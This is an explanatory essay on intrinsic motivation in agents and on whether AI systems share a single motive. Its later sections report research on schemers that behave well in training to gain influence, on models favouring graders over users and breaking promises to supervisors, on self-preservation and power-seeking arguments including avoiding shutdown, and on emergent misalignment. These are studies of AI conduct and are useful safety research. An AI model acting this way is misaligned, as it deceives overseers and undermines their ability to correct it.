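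Progress is harder to measure than error. If the agent compares two versions of its model on a single event, a lucky guess can make the older version look better. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, deal with this by training a second network to estimate how large the older model's errors usually are in a given situation. The reward is

r = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

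For static, the two terms are about equal, so the agent gets almost no reward. In tests with added noise, this agent explored more of a 3D maze than agents with other intrinsic rewards, and scored higher on Atari games. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions about the noise, that the reward is zero exactly when the agent has learned nothing. They also say the reward rises with the information gained, but their theorem shows only that it is at least a fixed multiple of that information, so a more informative experience could still bring a smaller reward.

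Measuring progress is also slow if the agent has to retrain its model after every observation. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether *in-context learning* could avoid this. Some networks can pick up a new pattern from examples in their input without changing their parameters, so an agent might use them to measure immediately how much an observation helped. They proved that no reward calculated from a finite number of these networks' predictions will match the information gained in every environment.

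Their best candidate measures how much an observation improves all later predictions. But today's weather helps predict tomorrow's even for someone who already understands the weather perfectly, so this measure can reward the agent when it has learned nothing new about how the world works. The method can come close to the ideal when the result of an action doesn't depend on what happened before, as in a series of separate laboratory tests.

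An agent driven by a perfect measure of learning progress might become very capable, but it would need some other reason to use its skills. A cook who can already make a flawless omelette makes no progress by making another for breakfast. An agent can also make progress at things that are no use to it, such as reciting a telephone directory.

### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a formal measure of control, which they called *empowerment*. It is close in spirit to effectance, the motive that Robert White had proposed in 1959. The empowerment of a situation s is

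E(s) = max I(action; next situation, given s)

where I is the number of bits that the next situation reveals about which action the agent took, and the maximum is over all ways of mixing its actions. If each action has a certain result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different results.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent on a grid that can move up, down, left or right. In the middle it can reach four different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave it where it is, so there are three possible results and its empowerment is about 1.6 bits. If every move took the agent to a random square, its empowerment would be zero, however many squares it could reach.

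An agent that looks only one step ahead can miss some of the control it has. Suppose a lamp lights up if the agent presses a button on exactly one of two turns. The first press has no visible effect, and an observer who sees only the second press and the lamp can't tell whether that press mattered. But the agent's choices on the two turns together determine whether the lamp lights up, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. Agents therefore need to measure empowerment over several steps, and the number of possible action sequences grows quickly with each step.

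Some evidence suggests that people care about control. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Brändle and colleagues in which adults playing an alchemy game tried to create elements that would make more reactions possible. In their own study, Lidayan, Du and colleagues let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without a goal or a score.

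The researchers recorded how many of the game's milestones each player reached, such as making a pickaxe. They also measured three quantities that the players might have been trying to increase: the variety of situations they visited, the information they gained and their empowerment. All three correlated with reaching more milestones in adults, but only variety and empowerment did in children. The researchers suggest that children gained information by trying many actions that had no effect.

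These correlations don't show that people want empowerment. Lidayan and colleagues added up each player's empowerment over every situation in the game and treated untried actions as giving almost no control. A player who got further for any reason would therefore tend to have a higher total. An agent trained to seek empowerment would have been a useful comparison, but the calculation required too much computing power at this scale.

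Lidayan and colleagues trained agents to seek either variety or new information, for a million steps each. Human adults explored further than both kinds of agent, taking about 2,700 actions on average. The agents that sought information did about as well as children, except that they covered less of the map. Lidayan and colleagues take the adults' lead as a sign that people have better intrinsic motives than these agents. But prior knowledge is at least as likely an explanation, because an adult already expects an axe to cut down a tree.

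Empowerment has a problem similar to the noisy television. An agent can get stuck on something that is easy to control and has many settings, such as an elaborate switch. Belikov points out that a robot with a notebook could get a high reward by filling it with random symbols, because it can see exactly what it wrote. Two agents could also reward each other by exchanging meaningless messages, as long as each reply depended predictably on the previous message.

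He doubts that a better formula can solve this problem, and proposes changing the environment instead. If every action uses energy, and low energy makes the agent's movements unreliable, the agent will lose control unless it finds food. It would then seek food as an instrumental goal, to preserve its control. This is only a proposed experiment, but it shows why empowerment is attractive as a single drive. Money, health and knowledge also increase what a person can do, so a wish for control could explain why people pursue all three.

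A drive for control is less good at explaining what people do with that control. People often give up options in return for something they want more. Becoming a surgeon closes off most other careers, and having a child closes off many ways of spending the next twenty years.

### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* seems to be the opposite of curiosity. According to the principle, living things persist by avoiding sensations that would be very improbable for their kind, such as those a fish would have out of water. Surprise is again −log₂ p(observation), but here p describes the sensations the creature expects over its lifetime if it stays alive and well.

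An animal usually can't calculate this surprise, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It can instead reduce *free energy*, which is never smaller than the surprise:

F = −log₂ p(o) + KL[ q(s) ‖ p(s | o) ]

Here o is the observation, s is its hidden cause, q(s) is what the animal currently believes about that cause, and p(s | o) is what it should believe. KL measures how much the two sets of beliefs differ, and is zero when they match.

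Suppose a lizard expects to be in the sun 90% of the time. Its skin feels cool 10% of the time in the sun and 90% of the time in the shade. Its skin now feels cool.

| What happens | Surprise | Error in belief | Free energy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| It still gives the sun a probability of 90% | 2.47 | 0.53 | 3.00 |
| It revises this to 50%, the correct figure | 2.47 | 0 | 2.47 |
| It moves, its skin warms, and it revises its belief again | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |

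Perception reduces free energy by correcting the lizard's beliefs, and action reduces it by changing what the lizard senses. Supporters see the principle as a possible unified theory of the mind because it describes both perception and action as ways of reducing the same quantity.

The best-known objection is the *dark-room problem*. A dark, silent room is highly predictable, so an animal that wants to avoid surprise should find one and stay there. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on what a creature expects. People expect to eat, move around and meet other people, so a person in a dark room would soon have sensations that are very improbable given those expectations. The lizard also finds the shade surprising, but if we reversed its expectations so that it expected shade 90% of the time, the same formula would keep it there.

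This answers the objection, but the expectations now play the role that drives play in other theories, so a creature that expects warmth, food and company still has three drives. A creature can also "expect" something in this sense without predicting it. A starving man may correctly predict that he won't eat today, but under this theory he must still "expect" food, because otherwise he would have no reason to look for it.

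Critics, including Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone in 2020, have complained that such replies make the theory too flexible. A theorist can say that a woman who stays at home expected to be there, and that one who jumps out of an aeroplane expected an exciting life. The reward hypothesis has the same weakness when a theorist can choose the reward after seeing the behaviour.

Friston accepts that the principle can't be falsified. In a 2018 interview he compared it to the principle of stationary action in physics and said researchers can only ask whether particular systems conform to it. That is reasonable for a mathematical framework, but a framework that fits every possible set of motives can't be evidence that people share the same motives. Researchers can test a particular model if they specify the animal's expectations before they see what it does.

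Agents built on the principle use a method called *active inference*. They choose the actions with the lowest *expected free energy*, which one can write as

expected free energy = −(how well the outcomes should match its preferences) − (the information it should gain)

Such an agent explores when it is uncertain, so it wouldn't necessarily sit still even in a safe place. It has two aims, reducing uncertainty and satisfying its preferences, and its designers still have to supply the preferences.

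In 2025 Conor Heins and colleagues reported that AXIOM, an agent that uses active inference, learned ten simple video games within 10,000 steps each. It did at least as well as DreamerV3 after the same amount of practice. But the team designed the games, and AXIOM had a built-in assumption that its world consists of separate objects, which suits such games very well. The games also gave it points. The result is good evidence for the whole design but little evidence that avoiding surprise was responsible.

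In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues tried a more direct test by connecting living neurons in a dish to a simulated game of Pong. The cells received regular electrical signals when the paddle hit the ball and irregular ones when it missed. Their rallies became longer within minutes, as expected if the cells changed their activity to avoid unpredictable input. Other learning rules might produce the same improvement, and keeping a ball in play requires far less than general intelligence.

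The noisy television can also trap agents of this kind. *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (2026) describes a study in which Tinker, Doya and Tani used the principle to build agents with two forms of curiosity. Random noise in the observations could trap agents that sought prediction errors, but agents that sought changes in their beliefs about hidden causes were more robust.

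### Agents that generate their own goals

In *Subjective functions* (December 2025), Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman questions whether researchers should be looking for one ultimate objective. He suggests that the ability to make up new objectives may be a distinctive feature of human intelligence. Natural selection may have produced all biological intelligence, he says, but in practice this doesn't tell us much about how intelligence works.

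He calls a rule for choosing goals a *subjective function*, because it depends on the state of the agent as well as on the world. His main example is *expected prediction error*, the total of the reward prediction errors that an agent can expect if it pursues a goal. These are the same errors that dopamine neurons seem to signal. Let V̂₀ be the reward the agent expects at the start, and V̂₁ and V̂₂ its estimates after one and two steps. The first two errors, with the later one discounted, add up to

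(r₁ + γV̂₁ − V̂₀) + γ(r₂ + γV̂₂ − V̂₁) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V̂₂ − V̂₀

The two terms containing V̂₁ cancel. If we add more steps, each new estimate cancels in the same way, and discounting shrinks the last one towards zero. What remains is the total discounted reward minus the original estimate. On average, then,

expected prediction error = V − V̂

or the true value of pursuing the goal minus the agent's estimate of it. The derivation assumes that the estimates stay fixed, or change only slowly, while the errors add up.

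Suppose a girl is choosing a piano piece to learn. If success is worth 1 and we ignore discounting, the value of each piece is her chance of learning to play it.

| Piece | True value | Her estimate | Expected prediction error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One she has mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| One that is easier than she thinks | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| One that she knows is impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One that is harder than she thinks | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

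The second piece attracts her most. Once she can play it reliably, the difference between her estimate and the true value falls to zero, and she looks for another piece. An agent that only maximised reward would keep playing the piece it had mastered. She also differs from an agent that seeks errors of any kind, because she wants only pleasant surprises and so avoids goals that are likely to disappoint her.

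People return to things that no longer surprise them, such as a favourite song, so Gershman also considers a mixture, V − (1 − α)V̂, where α is between 0 and 1. When α is 0, known pleasures do not motivate the agent, and when α is 1, only value motivates it.

He cites experiments by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz (2023) with four- and five-year-olds. In one, some pencils hung within easy reach on a wall, and others were so high that a child had to jump for them. Most children told to get a pencil took a low one, but those invited to play a game to get the pencil tended to jump for a high one. In the other experiment, a box of stickers stood at the end of a spiral marked on the floor. Every child told to get the stickers walked straight to the box, but most of those invited to play followed the spiral.

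Gershman argues that the children were efficiently pursuing goals of their own. Jumping is a poor way to get a pencil, but it works well for finding out how high one can jump. He also mentions a man who visited 46,495 pubs to set a world record, an arbitrary goal that must have taken a good deal of planning.

These examples show that people can invent goals and work hard at them. They don't show that expected prediction error guides the choice, because learning progress and empowerment could also favour jumping. The children may have taken the invitation to play as a sign that the experimenter wanted something more interesting than the obvious solution. Gershman also cites more directly relevant experiments, in which adults and four-year-olds preferred tasks at which they were improving, but learning progress predicts the same preference.

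The theory also has a gap. To choose the second piano piece, the girl must suspect that her estimate is too low. If she knew by how much, she could correct it, and the piece would lose its appeal. Gershman says that an agent has to anticipate which goals will turn out better than expected, and that it could perhaps learn this from how similar goals turned out. He acknowledges that his framework is not yet a practical algorithm, and that nobody knows how well it would work with a vast number of possible goals.

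The proposal is also partly compatible with the search for a single principle, because one rule generates all of the agent's many goals. Gershman notes that one could even rewrite the whole system as an ordinary reinforcement learner by treating the agent's goals and internal state as part of its situation. If he is right, people may choose their goals in the same way even if they have no goal in common.

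### What AI agents do without a task

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at MIT on what current AI systems do when nobody gives them a goal. The researchers gave coding assistants control of a body on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. They ran thirteen copies of the same system for 30 hours each. The island and the current conversation reset every hour, but the agents kept their notes.

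The agents built towers, climbed hills, spelled names with cubes and set up games of bowling. One tested whether it could throw a block higher while jumping, and recorded that it could. Another spent most of its time laying out pictures, such as butterflies and sailboats, and never climbed a platform.

The researchers later gave the agents four measurable tasks, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time. Agents that had spent time on the island generally did better than new ones. When the researchers deleted an agent's notes on a technique, the agent did worse at the task that required that technique, and deleting a false belief improved performance. So the agents did learn useful skills by pursuing goals they had set themselves.

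But the instructions described the agents as curious and easily bored, and software prompted them to continue whenever they stopped. They had also learned from a vast body of human writing, much of it about people exploring and playing. The experiment therefore can't show that a drive like learning progress produced the behaviour.

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard, requiring a curious agent to predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions from experience, choose actions because it expects to learn from them, and retain what it learns. In their view, current language-model agents explore by producing varied outputs at random, while the model stays the same. The agents on the island partly meet this standard, since they kept useful knowledge in their notes. It is harder to tell from what they wrote whether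 they chose their experiments because they expected to learn from them.

### Combining curiosity, compression and control

If each of these rewards fails in a different way, combining them might help. The most explicit recent attempt is by Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, a research agenda that he describes as a working draft. His agent gets a reward for learning progress and pays for the resources it uses:

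value of a step = learning progress − cost of observing − cost of acting − cost of computing − cost of memory

Each penalty has its own weight, and the agent maximises the discounted total. Learning progress here means a fall in the number of bits the agent needs to encode its recent observations. Curiosity and compression are therefore the same thing, because an agent that predicts its observations better can encode them in fewer bits. The formula doesn't include control, but Csaky expects the agent to seek it anyway, because an agent that can see and do more will have more to learn.

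He turns this expectation and four others into hypotheses, and says what would count against each:

| Hypothesis | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Changes that increase learning progress also tend to increase control, and the reverse | Better prediction without better control on important tasks |
| An agent will pay for better senses and tools when they help it learn | It never pays for them despite clear benefits, or pays whatever the cost |
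| Costs and the need to survive push agents towards prediction even without a curiosity reward | Higher costs only make their behaviour collapse |
| Deciding when to look, act or think beats a fixed schedule with the same budget | A well-chosen fixed schedule does as well |
| Private notes to itself help an agent with long tasks | The notes become repetitive, or silent computation works better |

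The first hypothesis matters most for the idea of a single drive, because it would make curiosity and control much the same pursuit. But astronomers can predict an eclipse and cannot change it, and a driver can steer a car well without understanding the engine. Csaky allows for such exceptions, claiming only that the two go together over a substantial range of tasks. Unless someone specifies that range in advance, a defender of the hypothesis could say that every failure falls outside it.

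In the closest existing evidence, Lidayan and colleagues found that Crafter players who visited a greater variety of situations also had more empowerment. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily, so they suggest that agents might benefit from seeking variety early and control later. However, the researchers did not manipulate either one, and variety is not the same as learning progress. A proper test would give some agents a better way to learn and others a better way to act, then check whether the first group also acted better and the second also learned better.

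Even if the hypothesis survived that test, how heavily an agent weighs things like energy use would still need explaining. If one of two equally curious agents gives more weight to saving energy, it will sit and think while the other runs around and looks. Designers can choose these weights for a machine, but in an animal they would have to come from something like hunger and fatigue.

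## Do AI systems that can do many tasks share one motive?

Designers can choose the reward that trains a machine, but they can't be sure the trained machine will pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that earned a reward for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents tended to run past it to the end. The paper calls this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agents kept their abilities but pursued the wrong goal.

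"Collect the coin" and "run right" had earned the same reward in training, so the reward gave no reason to learn one over the other. More varied levels reduced the problem, but a few exceptions may not be enough. Suppose the coin is worth 1 point and is away from the right-hand end in one level in a thousand. An agent that always runs right still earns 99.9% of the possible reward, so training it to maximise its average reward hardly corrects the behaviour.

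*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training on *regret*, the best possible reward in a level minus the reward the agent got. The agent's regret is 0 in the ordinary levels and 1 in the unusual ones, so reducing its largest regret would correct its behaviour. In small grid worlds, existing regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralisation better than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the ideal behaviour.

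### What might a language model pursue?

A language model learns from prediction, examples and rewards, so it could end up with many different motives. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model*, an essay from an AI safety organisation, argues that very different motives would all produce highly rewarded behaviour in training. They would lead to different behaviour only when the task changes:

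| Candidate motive | What should happen on a new kind of task |
|---|---|
| Doing well on whatever is scored | The model does what it believes will score well, and becomes hard to predict if it thinks nothing is scored |
| Following instructions | It does what users and developers ask, even if something else would score better |
| Keeping to a learned character | It shows the same traits as before, and a change in one trait may bring changes in others |
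| A mix of narrow habits | Its behaviour depends on how closely the task resembles training, and changing one habit leaves most others alone |

The third candidate comes from a 2026 proposal by Marks, Lindsey and Olah. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) describes it as the view that a model learns from its training text to express many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. According to *R²A* (2026), the current conversation also affects which character appears.

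Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds the possibility of a *schemer*, a model that behaves well in training to gain influence it can later use for some other purpose. In training, it would look just like a model that wanted high scores for their own sake.

### Different goals can require the same subgoals

*The Selfish Machine* quotes the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's 2008 prediction that AI systems would have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless people built them not to. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea as the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some subgoals help with almost any final goal. Stuart Russell's version, quoted in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), is that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives Bostrom's list of these subgoals: staying in existence,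 keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

Agents can therefore look as if they share a drive when they don't. The curious agents that played Breakout avoided losing because a new game began with a familiar wall. An agent that wanted points would also avoid losing, because a lost game earns no more points. Someone who saw only how they played might think both had a drive to survive. Changing the game so that losing led to a level the agent had never seen would test this. The curious agents should then start to lose on purpose, while an agent that wanted to survive for its own sake would not.

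### When do most goals favour keeping options open?

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a mathematical version of the thesis. They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, which the agent can't influence. The fraction turns the discounted total into an average per step.

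Suppose a robot in a hallway can switch itself off for good or walk into a kitchen. From the kitchen it can go to a study, and it can stay in either room forever. Let the rewards for "off", "kitchen" and "study" be random numbers between 0 and 1. The power of being off is 1/2, the average of one such number. The power of being in the kitchen is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

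If the robot maximises its long-run average reward, it should switch itself off only when "off" has the highest of the three rewards, which happens a third of the time. Swapping the rewards for "off" and "kitchen" shows why staying on is favoured more often. The swap turns any rewards that favour switching off into rewards that favour staying on, but the reverse isn't always true. If the study has the highest reward, the robot should stay on both before and after the swap.

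The general theorem needs a similar symmetry, in which the options after one action include a copy of the options after the other. Turner and colleagues show that many environments in which an agent can be shut down have this symmetry. They also assume a finite number of states and an agent that acts optimally, and they leave extending the result to trained agents for later work. Unlike an agent rewarded for empowerment, these agents needn't value control. They keep their options open because that makes most rewards easier to get.

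Philosophers have objected to drawing strong predictions from such results. As *The Veto Variable* summarises his argument, J. Dmitri Gallow points out that randomly chosen desires make some choices more likely but guarantee none. In the example, a third of the reward functions still favour switching off, and developers don't choose rewards at random. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the thesis but notes that we often can't rank an agent's options by power. For instance, a student choosing between medicine and music gains some opportunities and loses others either way. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish a thesis strong enough to show that power-seeking AI is a major threat to humanity's survival.

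These objections do not refute the weaker claim that, as long as different goals sometimes favour the same subgoal, seeing many agents pursue it is poor evidence that they share a final goal.

### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then gave each outcome x an average value μₓ and a variance σₓ², and fitted these to the choices using

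P(x chosen over y) = Φ[ (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ]

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the average values differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger language models had more consistent preferences. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in 25% of sets of three options, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. The researchers concluded that value systems emerge in language models as the models get larger.

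A coherent ranking needn't come from a single motive, just as people can compare food and money on one scale while wanting them for different reasons. The models' rankings also come only from stated preferences about hypothetical outcomes.

Later studies disagree about how stable these preferences are. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found serious limitations in surveys that treat cultural values as stable properties of a model. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the values models express in short answers and in long ones.

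*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, covering more than 1.2 million choices by five models. Rewording alone had little effect, as Mazeika and colleagues had claimed. In one model's rankings of countries, paraphrasing made a significant difference in 10% of comparisons. But changing the task for which the model made its choice, for example from a news article to a Reddit post, made a significant difference in 37%.

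Trhlik and colleagues also had the models compare 50 of the outcomes in five contexts. The overall order hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of them. For the typical pair of outcomes, the value of one relative to the other varied by a factor of 2.47. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. With a news article, a Reddit post or no context, it did so for none of the regions.

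This is evidence against a fixed scale of values, but it is compatible with some kinds of single motive. A model whose only motive was to write what its reader expected would also make different choices in different contexts. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to separate changes in preference from changes in the model's estimate of what the user wanted.

### Do the preferences affect what models do?

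If models want the outcomes they rank highly, they should work harder to bring them about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted a ranking of outcomes for each model, and these rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won.

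Judges who couldn't see the outcome compared pieces that models wrote for outcomes they ranked highly with pieces they wrote for outcomes they ranked low. Pieces for the higher-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because pieces they wrote when urged to make an effort won 76.8% of the time. Calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped (61.2%). Models did worse when success would fund something harmful, so they hadn't simply ignored the outcome.

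These results fit a system that follows instructions or acts out a learned character better than one that pursues the outcomes it ranks highly. A system can evidently choose coherently between outcomes without those preferences motivating much of its other behavior.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) found more consistency when models had to do the tasks they chose. They had 20 models choose between longer and shorter versions of a task, among questions to answer, and among pieces of professional work. The models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones. They also avoided questions when the asker wouldn't like the honest answer. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer preference cycles.

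The models largely agreed about which kinds of question they preferred, with a typical rank correlation of 0.79, but agreed less about occupations (0.5 to 0.6). Similar training could produce similar preferences without a shared goal. A wish to please users could explain why models avoid telling unwelcome truths, but it less clearly explains why they avoid sorting words or working in real estate. The models' favourite questions had answers that resembled what models write when they are free to write anything. This preference might be a motive, or models might just choose text they are already likely to produce.

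### Narrow training can change behaviour broadly

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. The models seem to have learned something about what kind of character would write insecure code for an unsuspecting user. If they had only learned a habit of writing that code, the course material should have had the same effect.

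The 2026 paper looked for this character inside a model. It found a small set of activity patterns that existed before the narrow training and were shared across bad examples from four unrelated domains. Removing these patterns during training reduced the rate of broad misconduct from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been trained on the bad examples raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

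The researchers both removed and added the supposed cause, so their results are strong evidence that many behaviours draw on a shared representation. They are weaker evidence for a motive, because a model might use one idea of a villain across many behaviours, as an actor does across scenes, without wanting what the villain wants.

Other results suggest there is more than one such representation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. When the researchers strengthened a pattern of activity associated with honesty, the honesty score rose to at least 74.6%, well above its original level, but at least half of the misaligned answers remained.

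The broad change is also uneven. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that it affected some questions much more than others, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the usual score changes substantially with the choice of judge and threshold, and can fail to distinguish misconduct from a general loss of ability. The paper therefore measures eight kinds of misconduct separately and compares each kind of bad training with a harmless equivalent.

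A character also doesn't seem to control everything a model does. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), models chose their own goals while learning a task, and most chose differently from people. Telling them to act like human participants made little difference.

### Do models pursue whatever is scored?

In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader often scores a model's work. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that models rewarded for exploiting their graders also behaved worse in other situations. The models might have either acquired a bad character or learned to pursue high scores in general.

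*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested the second possibility. A model that seeks high scores and one that pursues what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code while users preferred single ones, and in the other's, these preferences were reversed.

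Suppose the first copy uses double quotation marks in 90% of its programs and the second in 30%. The difference of 60 percentage points means that the model follows the grader's preference, while a negative difference would mean that it follows the users'. The researchers didn't state these preferences in a prompt because the model might treat the prompt as a test and choose whatever the testers seemed to want.

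They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, developers and an invented European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

The researchers then used documents about honesty. In one task, a model had to promise its supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewarded finishing and the developers wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if it had read the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second honesty test showed a similar pattern.

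Two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests also became more sensitive to the grader's supposed preference in coding style, which was unrelated to the cheating. The average shift towards that preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

This is the best evidence so far that one motive can affect a model's behaviour on different tasks. In separate experiments, changing o3's beliefs about the grader's taste in code changed its coding style, and changing its beliefs about the grader's view of honesty changed how often it broke a promise. But the evidence about how the motive grows comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as something a model does in particular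 settings, not as a trait it either has or lacks. Their method also can't distinguish a model that wants high scores for their own sake from a schemer.

A model that pursued high scores on every task would still have to work out what each grader rewarded and how to produce it. Højmark and colleagues cite an experiment by Anthropic that begins to address how such a motive affects performance. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The reward may have fallen because the model cheated less or because it became less capable. Repeating the experiment on tasks that offer no way to cheat would help separate these explanations.
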